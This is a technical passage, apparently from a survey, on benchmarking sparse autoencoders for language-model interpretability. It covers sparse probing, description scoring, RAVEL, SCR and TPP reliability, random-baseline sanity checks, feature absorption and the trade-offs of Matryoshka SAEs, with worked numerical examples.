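It isn't clear that all 20 should remain. GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful SAE ought to show different features when the model responds differently to a new wording. Some of the substitutions may also have changed the meaning, since a word with several senses has different synonyms for each. Ladner and Althoff therefore attribute much of the remaining instability to the model.

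Their figures don't separate the two causes. A fairer test of the SAE would compare features only on real paraphrases that hardly change the original model's output probabilities. Even then, some differences could be legitimate, because the model may reach the same prediction from two wordings by different intermediate steps.

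## Recovering concepts that a benchmark defines

A user can test readout preservation and behaviour preservation without knowing what any single feature means. Concept recovery concerns the features themselves. Take a concept for which every text has a label $y$, such as French or not French. For a set $S$ of features, let $z_S$ be their entries in the SAE's code. Recovery with $k$ features is the best accuracy on new texts that a linear classifier can reach with only $k$ of them:

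$$R_k(y)=\max_{|S|=k}\ \text{accuracy}(y \mid z_S).$$

An SAE recovers a concept if $R_k$ is high for a small $k$, usually between one and five. If accuracy is high only when the classifier uses the whole code, as with the rotated code described earlier, the concept is decodable but not recovered.

A feature can be easy to describe without detecting any labelled concept, and a feature that detects French perfectly might get a bad description.

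Researchers choose the labels, and a language model may not divide up text in the same way. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues took the labels from five data sets: occupations in short biographies, product types and sentiment in Amazon reviews, languages in European Parliament texts, programming languages on GitHub, and news topics. The measures that depend on these labels showed substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on the much larger Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents concepts like professions only weakly.

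### Sparse probing

Sparse probing estimates $R_k$ in three steps:

1. Run the SAE on each text and average every feature's value over the tokens.
2. Keep the $k$ features whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept.
3. Fit a logistic regression to those features on 4,000 texts and record its accuracy on 1,000 others.

Suppose 100 of 200 texts are French, and the SAE has five features for French, one each for news (40 texts), recipes (20), law (20), poetry (10) and sport (10). Each feature has a value of 1 on its own texts and 0 elsewhere. With $k=1$, the probe uses only the news feature. It classifies 40 French texts and all 100 non-French texts correctly, for an accuracy of 70%. With $k=5$, it uses all five features and classifies every text correctly.

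If the frozen model represents French news and French recipes separately, this SAE has correctly recovered that separation. It scores 70% at $k=1$ only because the benchmark's label, "French", covers both.

The second step can also miss the best feature. If the sport feature had a value of 10 instead of 1, its average difference would be 1.0, compared with 0.4 for news. The probe would then use the sport feature and score 55%, although a better single feature exists.

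A later version, sae-probes, builds on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and uses 113 data sets instead of five. It also uses cross-validation to set the strength of the probe's penalty for each task.

### Scoring descriptions

Automated description scoring, often called autointerp, needs no labelled concepts. SAEBench picks 1,000 features at random, leaving out those that are never active. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. The model then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate the feature. Four of the 14 were chosen because they activate the feature, and the other ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions.

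If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" is right on 10 of 14, or 71%, so a score of 0.84 is only about 13 percentage points better than that.

The score also mixes the quality of the description with the interpretability of the feature, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that the two are hard to separate. A random sample of features can hide problems too. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that some scored well on existing measures even though the features contributing most to the model's computation were less interpretable and more redundant.

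Description scores can improve while concept recovery gets worse. When Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionaries from 4,000 to 65,000 features, description scores generally rose, but feature absorption got worse for every kind of SAE. It worsened only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once.

### Editing and deleting features

RAVEL tests the editing of single facts. The SAE encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a trained mask selects which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder turns the edited code back into an activation, and the frozen model runs on it. The cause score measures how often the model now places Paris in Japan. The isolation score measures how often it still completes a sentence about the language of Paris with "French". The RAVEL score is the average of the two. A supervised method trained for the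 same task scored 0.87.

Changing a few key features may change the model's answer even if many other features also carry the concept. Karvonen and colleagues therefore added two measures that set the chosen features to zero, which should remove a concept only if those features capture all of it.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The test deletes the features most associated with gender, then measures accuracy on biographies where gender and profession are unrelated:

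$$\text{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If deletion raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and $A_{\text{best}}$ is 90%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes, such as dentists, architects and attorneys, with one probe for each. It deletes the features most important to one class and compares the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the others:

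$$\text{TPP}=\text{average drop for the chosen class}-\text{average drop for the other classes}.$$

If deleting the dentist features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 points and the others' by 2, dentists contribute 0.18.

SAEBench has three further measures. Absorption tests whether features for a word's first letter fail to activate on some words that start with that letter. Unlearning suppresses features that are common in hazardous biology texts but rare in ordinary ones, and records how far the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions falls while its accuracy on unrelated questions stays above 99%. Loss recovered, which Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4, instead measures how well the SAE preserves the model's behaviour.

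### How much scores change by chance

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the main SAEBench measures by repeating them on one fixed SAE, following them during training, and comparing them with known features in synthetic data. Chanin also co-authored SAEBench.

For the first test, Chanin ran each measure five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, so any variation is measurement noise. If the standard deviation is $s$, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ is estimated from only five runs, two SAEs must differ by about $3.93s$ for the gap to be significant at the 95% level.

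| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Description scoring | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
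| SCR, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 features deleted | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP with 10 features, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

These thresholds help in judging earlier results, although noise varies between SAEs and tests. Naihin and Stambler's new encoder improved the accuracy of the best single feature by 14.6 points on Qwen3-8B, far above the 3.5-point threshold for sparse probing at $k=1$, and by 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, just below it.

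### Scores that fall during training

The thresholds cover only the noise in the evaluation, and retraining the same SAE from a different seed adds more. To measure this, Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, each from three seeds, and recorded 34 scores. Only seven scores clearly distinguished the four SAEs: four basic statistics such as reconstruction error, sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$, and RAVEL. On both ordinary sparse probing at $k=1$ and SCR with 10 features deleted, a different SAE scored best for each seed.

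Larger differences between SAEs are easier to detect. In a second experiment, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens and compared the spread between them on each measure with that measure's fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio of spread to fluctuation was 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for description scoring.

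Some scores got worse as training went on. TPP fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more features deleted, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with the standard 10 features.

Chanin counts this against the measures, arguing that training should improve an SAE. This argument isn't conclusive, because training reduces reconstruction error, which is a different goal from recovering concepts, and could spread a concept over more features in the process. A measure of concept recovery should then fall. Settling the question requires data in which the true features are known.

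### A test with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built such data. They generate artificial activations with 768 numbers from 16,384 features, each with a known direction:

1. Choose which features are active. The most common is active 40% of the time and the rarest 0.05%. About two-thirds of the features belong to family trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together.
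2. Give each active feature a strength.
3. Multiply each direction by its strength, and add up the results together with a fixed offset.

About 34 features are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 features of their own because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than the model they describe.

Two scores measure how well an SAE finds the true features. The first, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs SAE features with true features one to one and averages how closely their directions match:

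$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{(i,j)}|\cos(w_j,d_i)|.$$

Here $w_j$ is an SAE feature's direction, $d_i$ is the true direction paired with it, and $P$ is the number of pairs. The pairing maximizes the total. The second score, F1, measures whether an SAE feature is active at the right times. It combines precision, the share of the SAE feature's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the true feature's activations that the SAE feature detects.

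No SAE recovered the concepts perfectly, even though the data exactly fit the assumptions behind SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, while probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their active features one at a time, explained the most variance but scored poorly on MCC and F1.

Chanin used these data to test sparse probing, TPP and SCR on 35 SAEs of five kinds. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and MCC. A correlation of 1 means the measure ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC, and −1 means it reverses the order.

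| Measure | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one true feature, $k=1$ | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing for one true feature, $k=16$ | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of true features, $k=16$ | 0.87 |
| TPP, 10 features deleted | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 features deleted | 0.60 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.65 |
| SCR, 100 features deleted | −0.15 |
| SCR, 500 features deleted | −0.64 |

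The combinations imitate labels that don't match a single feature. For example, a model might represent "starts with L" as two features, one for capital L and one for lower-case l.

Sparse probing did reasonably well, though at $k=16$ it hardly distinguished good SAEs from one another. Almost all exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP with 10 features was unrelated to MCC. It even tracked MCC better on features too rare for the SAEs to have room for (0.42) than on features they should have learned.

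Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, made of the 4,096 most common true features with exactly the right activations, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although SCR with 10 features looks acceptable in the table. On variants of the data, with five trained SAEs each, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90.

This makes it much less likely that the falling scores reflected a real loss of concepts. Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all, and the evidence supports that advice for comparisons between SAEs. The same evidence weakens part of Karvonen's comparison of training methods, described earlier. The evidence that training on output KL throughout harms concept recovery now comes mainly from RAVEL and absorption.

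Sae-probes is the best-supported measure. It can resolve differences of less than one percentage point on a fixed SAE, but even it has trouble separating small variants of one design. RAVEL and description scoring have not been validated against known features, because the synthetic data contain no language and come with no language model to edit. The data may also leave out important properties of real activations, such as features that don't lie along a single direction.

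### Half an SAE can get full marks

In another check, Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's decoder, so that every feature kept its activity but got another feature's direction. A second control had random weights and the same average number of active features as the trained SAE.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
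| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Description scoring | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features deleted | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder directions ruins the reconstruction but doesn't change the probing and description scores, because these scores depend only on when each feature is active, which the encoder determines. They can't establish that the frozen model uses a feature's direction. Anyone who plans to steer the model by adding that direction to an activation therefore needs separate evidence, from RAVEL or a direct test.

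The random SAE also did fairly well on probing, with an accuracy of 74%. With 16,000 features, some will match a labelled concept by luck. The same accuracy from a trained SAE may look like modest success, but it is no better than random features achieve.

### Comparisons with partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turned this kind of control into a broader challenge. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three versions that couldn't learn everything:

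- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions, while the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

If the usual measures show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should beat all three easily. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features.

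| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| RAVEL | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on description scoring, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random SAEs match trained ones, and that the standard measures can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

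No single baseline matched the trained SAE on both sparse probing and RAVEL. The frozen decoder came closest on probing but did badly on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing at $k=1$ and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. At $k=5$, the best baseline was still 3 to 8% behind.

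Chanin's shuffled decoder also helps explain these results, because sparse probing and description scoring ignore the decoder. An SAE with a frozen decoder can therefore still learn everything they measure. The frozen encoder is the fairer control for these two metrics, and it did worse. At $k=5$ it was 12 points behind the trained SAE, about the same gap Chanin found with random weights, and only about 30% of its features had description scores above 0.7.

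The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Write a direction's random starting point as $r$ and let $u$ be any direction perpendicular to it. The limit allows

$$0.8\,r+0.6\,u.$$

In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost any useful direction is nearly perpendicular to $r$, so the feature can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that direction. Two random directions typically have a similarity of around 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature, but it can still learn a lot without getting that close. This can't fully explain the results, though, because RAVEL fell no further than 0.681 when they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31.

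RAVEL has a different problem at the other two layers. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing fails every cause test but passes every isolation test, so it averages about 0.5. Similar RAVEL scores at these layers therefore mean only that none of the SAEs could edit facts well.

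### How many true features SAEs recover

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered when an SAE direction matched it closely. The SAEs had the right number of features and the right sparsity.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs (JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered three. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

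This clearly shows that an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong features. The percentages probably don't carry over to language models, because the true features are packed so tightly into 100 dimensions that each overlaps strongly with some other, much more than in SynthSAEBench. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its partly random versions were again competitive.

On SynthSAEBench itself, Korznikov and colleagues again found that TopK came closest to the true directions. With 20 active features, its average best match was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three. These figures are averages over true features, including rare ones, so they can't be compared directly with the MCC of Chanin's narrower SAEs.

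Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new kind of SAE and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines on each measure. Other papers use similar controls. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares its matched features with features from SAEs whose decoders are random, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) checks whether measures can distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations.

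### The benchmark's concepts and the model's own

A high sparse-probing score shows that a few features predict the benchmark's labels on texts like those in the test. It doesn't show that the frozen model uses the concept, or even that it learned the concept in training.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Although these models had learned nothing, their SAE features got description scores similar to those from trained models. This is probably because even random layers pass on information about which words they received, so a feature can respond to a recognisable group of words.

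Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with more measures. The SAEs for the trained model were only slightly better than those for the random model on description scoring, but far better on sparse probing. Labels therefore help separate what a model has learned from what is already in the text. The separation is incomplete, because an ordinary probe on the activations reached 84% accuracy even with the random model, compared with 94% with the trained one.

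Learned features can also be clearly better than random ones outside SAEBench. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE codes to match corresponding entries, giving more weight to rare features. On three biomedical tests, the SAE's mean reciprocal rank was 0.10 to 0.13 higher than that of a random dictionary with the same size and average sparsity. This score is 1 when the correct match always comes first, and 0.5 when it always comes second. Part of the gap may come from the random dictionary's cruder thresholds, which left 11% of its features unused. The result shows that the SAE learned useful structure, but not that the model relies on the same features.

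To show that a model uses particular features, researchers have to change them and observe what the model does. RAVEL does this, but the facts to be changed still come from a benchmark, and the mask is trained to find whichever features produce the desired answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a test by Makelov and colleagues that starts from the model instead. Earlier research had worked out how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete certain sentences, and Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing a few SAE features could control the variables in that process. SAEs with frozen random decoders did markedly worse than trained ones, a difference that had barely shown up on several standard measures. Karvonen and colleagues note that such a test is hard to extend to many concepts because it requires detailed knowledge of how the model performs the task.

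## Why sparsity can make concepts less clean

A low concept-recovery score can come from a poor benchmark, but an SAE can also miss concepts that the frozen model represents cleanly. SAE training minimises reconstruction error and the number of active features, and neither term measures whether the features capture concepts cleanly. The SAE can reduce the number of active features by leaving a general feature off in some cases where its concept is present, and it can lower the error by blending concepts that occur together into one feature.

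### A gap in a general feature

Suppose 20% of the tokens in some text start with S, including the 5% that are the word "short". The frozen model represents "starts with S" with a unit vector $g$ and "short" with a perpendicular unit vector $s$. Its activation is $g+s$ for "short", $g$ for other tokens that start with S, and zero for everything else.

A clean SAE has one feature for each concept. Its feature for words starting with S is active on 20% of tokens and its "short" feature on 5%, an average of 0.25 active features per token. Another SAE gives the "short" feature the sum of the two directions, $g+s$, and leaves the S feature inactive on "short". It reconstructs every activation equally well with an average of 0.20 active features per token, but its S feature misses a quarter of the words starting with S.

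Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved that a sparsity penalty favours it. Their proof moves from the first SAE to the second in small steps, with $\delta$ rising from 0 to 1:

| Feature | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Value on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with S | $g-\delta s$ | $g$ | $1-\delta$ |
| "Short" | $s$ | $s+\delta g$ | 1 |

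The reconstruction of "short" is $(1-\delta)g+(s+\delta g)=g+s$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The average L1 penalty is

$$0.15\times 1+0.05\times(2-\delta)=0.25-0.05\,\delta.$$

The penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, so gradient descent leads to full absorption. The proof allows the second decoder direction to grow longer than one, which most SAE training does not. If its length is fixed at one, the "short" feature has a value of 1.41 at full absorption and the penalty is about 0.22, still less than the 0.25 without absorption.

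Absorption harms concept recovery here, but neither faithfulness goal. The reconstruction is perfect, so refitted probes have no readout distortion and splicing leaves the model's outputs unchanged. A probe on the whole code still finds every S word, because it can add the two features' values. But on a test with equal numbers of S words and other words, the S feature alone is right 87.5% of the time instead of 100%. Setting the S feature to zero also fails to remove the concept from "short".

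### Absorption in trained SAEs

Chanin and colleagues first trained a small SAE on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four. When one feature could occur only together with the most common one, the SAE absorbed the common feature into the rarer one but still learned the other two correctly.

The SAE's version of the general feature doesn't always turn off completely when the specific feature is active. When the general feature varied in strength, the SAE's version typically stayed weakly active, at about 0.22 instead of 1. When the specific feature occurred on its own 5% of the time, the SAE's version of the general feature fell only to 0.67.

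In real models, Chanin and colleagues studied features for a token's first letter, because the correct label is known for every token. A layer-3 Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-2B has a feature that looks like a detector for words starting with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. The "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

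The frozen model depends on this feature's S component to name the first letter of "short". Of all the features active on "short", this one had by far the largest effect on that ability when Chanin and colleagues removed it. After they took the S component out of the feature's direction, removing the feature had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on tokens whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly. The absorption rate is the share of these tokens on which every main feature for the letter is inactive, while one other feature points partly along the probe's direction and affects the model's spelling clearly more than any other. The rate was higher with larger dictionaries and with fewer active features. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on other models.

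The absorption rate probably understates the problem, since it misses partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorption. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has moved the letter information to another token. SAEBench's version covers all these cases by measuring how much of the probe's direction each feature supplies.

Allowing more features to be active reduces absorption but increases false positives. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, first-letter features at low L0 were usually right when active but missed many words. Those at high L0 caught more words but were wrong more often when active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern in SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known.

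### What counts as a true trade-off

Absorption alone does not show that a user must choose between faithfulness and interpretability. The user of an SAE faces a true trade-off between two goals if some available SAEs are better on one goal, but all of those are worse on the other.

Two measures can rank SAEs differently without any such trade-off. Suppose one SAE has an output KL of 0.10 and detects a concept with 80% accuracy, and another has an output KL of 0.20 and an accuracy of 90%. A third SAE with an output KL of 0.08 and an accuracy of 92% would be better than both on both measures. Removing the dominant component before training, described earlier, was a partial step in this direction because it reduced the damage from splicing and left concept recovery almost unchanged.

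Experiments can therefore disprove a trade-off by producing a better SAE, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A proof of the trade-off has to cover every SAE of the kind in question.

The answer also depends on which SAEs count as available. The S example allows three:

| SAE | Active features per token | Squared error | S words that the S feature finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, clean | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |
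| Both features, absorbed | 0.20 | 0 | 75% |
| S feature only | 0.20 | 0.05 | 100% |

A user who allows 0.25 active features per token faces no trade-off between the three goals, because the first SAE is the best on all of them. A limit of 0.20 rules out that SAE and leaves the other two. One has a gap in the S feature. The other has lost "short" altogether, so no refitted probe can find it and the frozen model can't respond to it. Choosing between them is a real trade-off, but it comes from the limit on active features, and sparsity isn't one of the user's goals.

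### Too few active features

A low limit on active features also leads to mixing. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions of length one for French and past tense, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. If 20% of inputs are in the past tense but not French, and 10% are both, a clean SAE loses one of the two concepts whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.10.

Now tilt the past-tense feature by 22.5 degrees towards French. Its error on inputs that are only in the past tense rises from 0 to 0.146, but its error on inputs with both concepts falls from 1 to 0.293. The average is

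$$0.2\times0.146+0.1\times0.293\approx0.059,$$

about 41% less than for the clean SAE. The past-tense feature now also adds some French to text that isn't French. If the SAE could use two features at a time, the clean version would have no error and tilting would gain nothing.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this in trained SAEs. They began with five features, of which two were active on average, and made the first more likely to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training mixed some of the first feature into each of its latents for the other four. When the first feature was less likely to occur with the others, training mixed in a negative amount of it instead.

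A larger test had 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. The SAE's incorrect dictionary would therefore look better than the true one on the usual plot of error against sparsity.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, because some small change towards mixed features always lowers it. So in their setting, there is a real trade-off between low reconstruction error and clean features when L0 is fixed at a low value. The trade-off disappears if L0 can be raised to 11, because the trained SAE then learns the true features exactly.

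Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many features stayed correct at an L0 of 18, while every feature was affected at an L0 of 5. An SAE learned the right features when its L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training, but it still had many wrong ones when its L0 was raised from 2 to 11.

The true number of active features in a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions as a guide to the correct L0. Features that mix the same concepts point in more similar directions, and in the toy model this average was lowest at the correct L0. They also trained BatchTopK SAEs with about 33,000 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing on over 100 tasks worked best at about the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

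This is good evidence that a very low L0 harms concept recovery, but weaker evidence that 200 is the right value. On Gemma-2-2B the average was nearly flat over a wide range of higher values, so it can rule out values that are too low but can't identify the best one. First-letter features in the Gemma Scope SAEs were cleanest at an L0 of 25–50 in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50–150 as a compromise, although RAVEL scores were best above 400. A single L0 may also be too high for some features and too low for others, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect of their SAE with an L0 of 750.

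### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address absorption by changing the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2.$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ features. For Gemma-2-2B, $\mathcal{M}$ contained five sizes, from 2,048 to the full 65,536. The early features appear in every reconstruction, so they tend to become general, while the later ones can specialise.

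In the S example, suppose the small dictionary contains just the S feature and the full one adds "short". If the S feature is active on every S word, the small dictionary reconstructs everything except the $s$ part of "short", and its average squared error is 0.05. If the S feature is inactive on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs neither part of "short", and the error doubles to 0.10. Absorption saves at most $0.05\lambda$ in sparsity penalty on the full code, so it no longer lowers the total loss if $\lambda$ is less than 1.

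The nested loss can also mix concepts, because the small dictionary has too few features. Tilting the S feature about 17 degrees towards "short" would lower the small dictionary's error from 0.05 to 0.035. The full dictionary's loss term counteracts this tilt but may not remove it completely, so some mixing can remain even where absorption is gone.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same data. With 40 active features, the results were:

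| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Matryoshka SAEs were also better at sparse probing at every L0 tested, and their description scores were similar to those of BatchTopK SAEs. They took about 50% longer to train.

At this L0, neither kind of SAE is better on both variance explained and absorption. This is consistent with a true trade-off, but comparing two designs can't rule out a third that does better on both. How much worse the SAE with cleaner features preserves behaviour depends on L0. With more active features, the two kinds had similar next-token loss after splicing, so the ordinary BatchTopK SAE had less clean first-letter features and preserved behaviour little or no better.

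Karvonen and colleagues compared seven kinds of SAE on the same model and layer. Besides those already described, they included Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and P-annealing, which gradually makes the L1 penalty behave more like a count of active features. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK scored best on loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, all but P-annealing and ReLU scored about the same.

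The SAEs ranked very differently on concept measures. With an L0 of 40–200, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical SAEs led by 30–40% on some measures, particularly SCR and absorption. SCR and TPP are too unreliable to add much, so the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes mainly from absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. P-annealing SAEs scored better than Gated SAEs on absorption but worse on loss recovered. ReLU SAEs were worst on loss recovered, yet those with an L0 above 200 had the highest single-feature probing scores.

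These reversals show that the measures differ, but they don't show that preserving behaviour better must make concepts less clean. They also limit the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which often had no advantage above an L0 of 200. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

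### What clean features must cost

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, try to calculate the cost of clean features for every possible SAE instead of comparing trained ones. They borrow from rate-distortion theory, the study of how much error a compressed message must contain. The rate $R$ is the average number of active features, and the distortion $D$ is the average squared error. They add a measure of how mixed the features are:

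$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_{\ell}\cos^2(\hat{v}_i,v_\ell)\Big),$$

where $\hat{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $v_\ell$ the true direction of concept $\ell$. A feature that matches one concept exactly contributes 0, and an equal mix of two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5. The past-tense feature tilted by 22.5 degrees contributes 0.15.

Their central quantity is the lowest rate that any SAE can reach within given limits on the other two:

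$$R^*(D_0,P_0)=\inf\{R(\theta): D(\theta)\le D_0,\ P(\theta)\le P_0\}.$$

Mencattini and colleagues prove that a stricter limit on mixing can never lower this rate. The proof needs no assumptions about the data, because a stricter limit only removes SAEs from the set to choose from. But removing SAEs may leave the lowest rate unchanged, as it would if the best SAE already met the stricter limit, so the theorem doesn't establish a trade-off. Their summary that cleaner features are "never a free lunch" is therefore stronger than what they prove.

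A second result puts a size on the cost, under much stronger assumptions. Concepts are perpendicular and either present at full strength or absent, the SAE has no biases, and each feature is a plain sum of concepts. For a clean SAE,

$$D+R=\text{average number of concepts per input}.$$

In a clean SAE, each occurrence of a concept adds either one active feature or one unit of squared error. In the S example, one clean SAE has 0.25 active features per token and no error, and the other has 0.20 active features and 0.05 squared error, so both total 0.25. The absorbed SAE has 0.20 active features and no error. A clean SAE therefore needs 0.05 more active features per token to match its zero error.

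This is a true trade-off between sparsity and clean features at a fixed error. But the theorem assumes that no clean SAE within the rate limit reconstructs as well as the best mixed one, which already implies that a clean SAE needs a higher rate to match it. The theorem adds only the minimum size of that increase.

The analysis is more informative about when mixing pays. Take three concepts and an SAE with two features, both of which may be active at once. Replacing a clean feature for concept $j$ with a joint feature for $i$ and $j$ lowers the error if

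$$p_{ij}+p_{ijk}>p_j+p_{jk},$$

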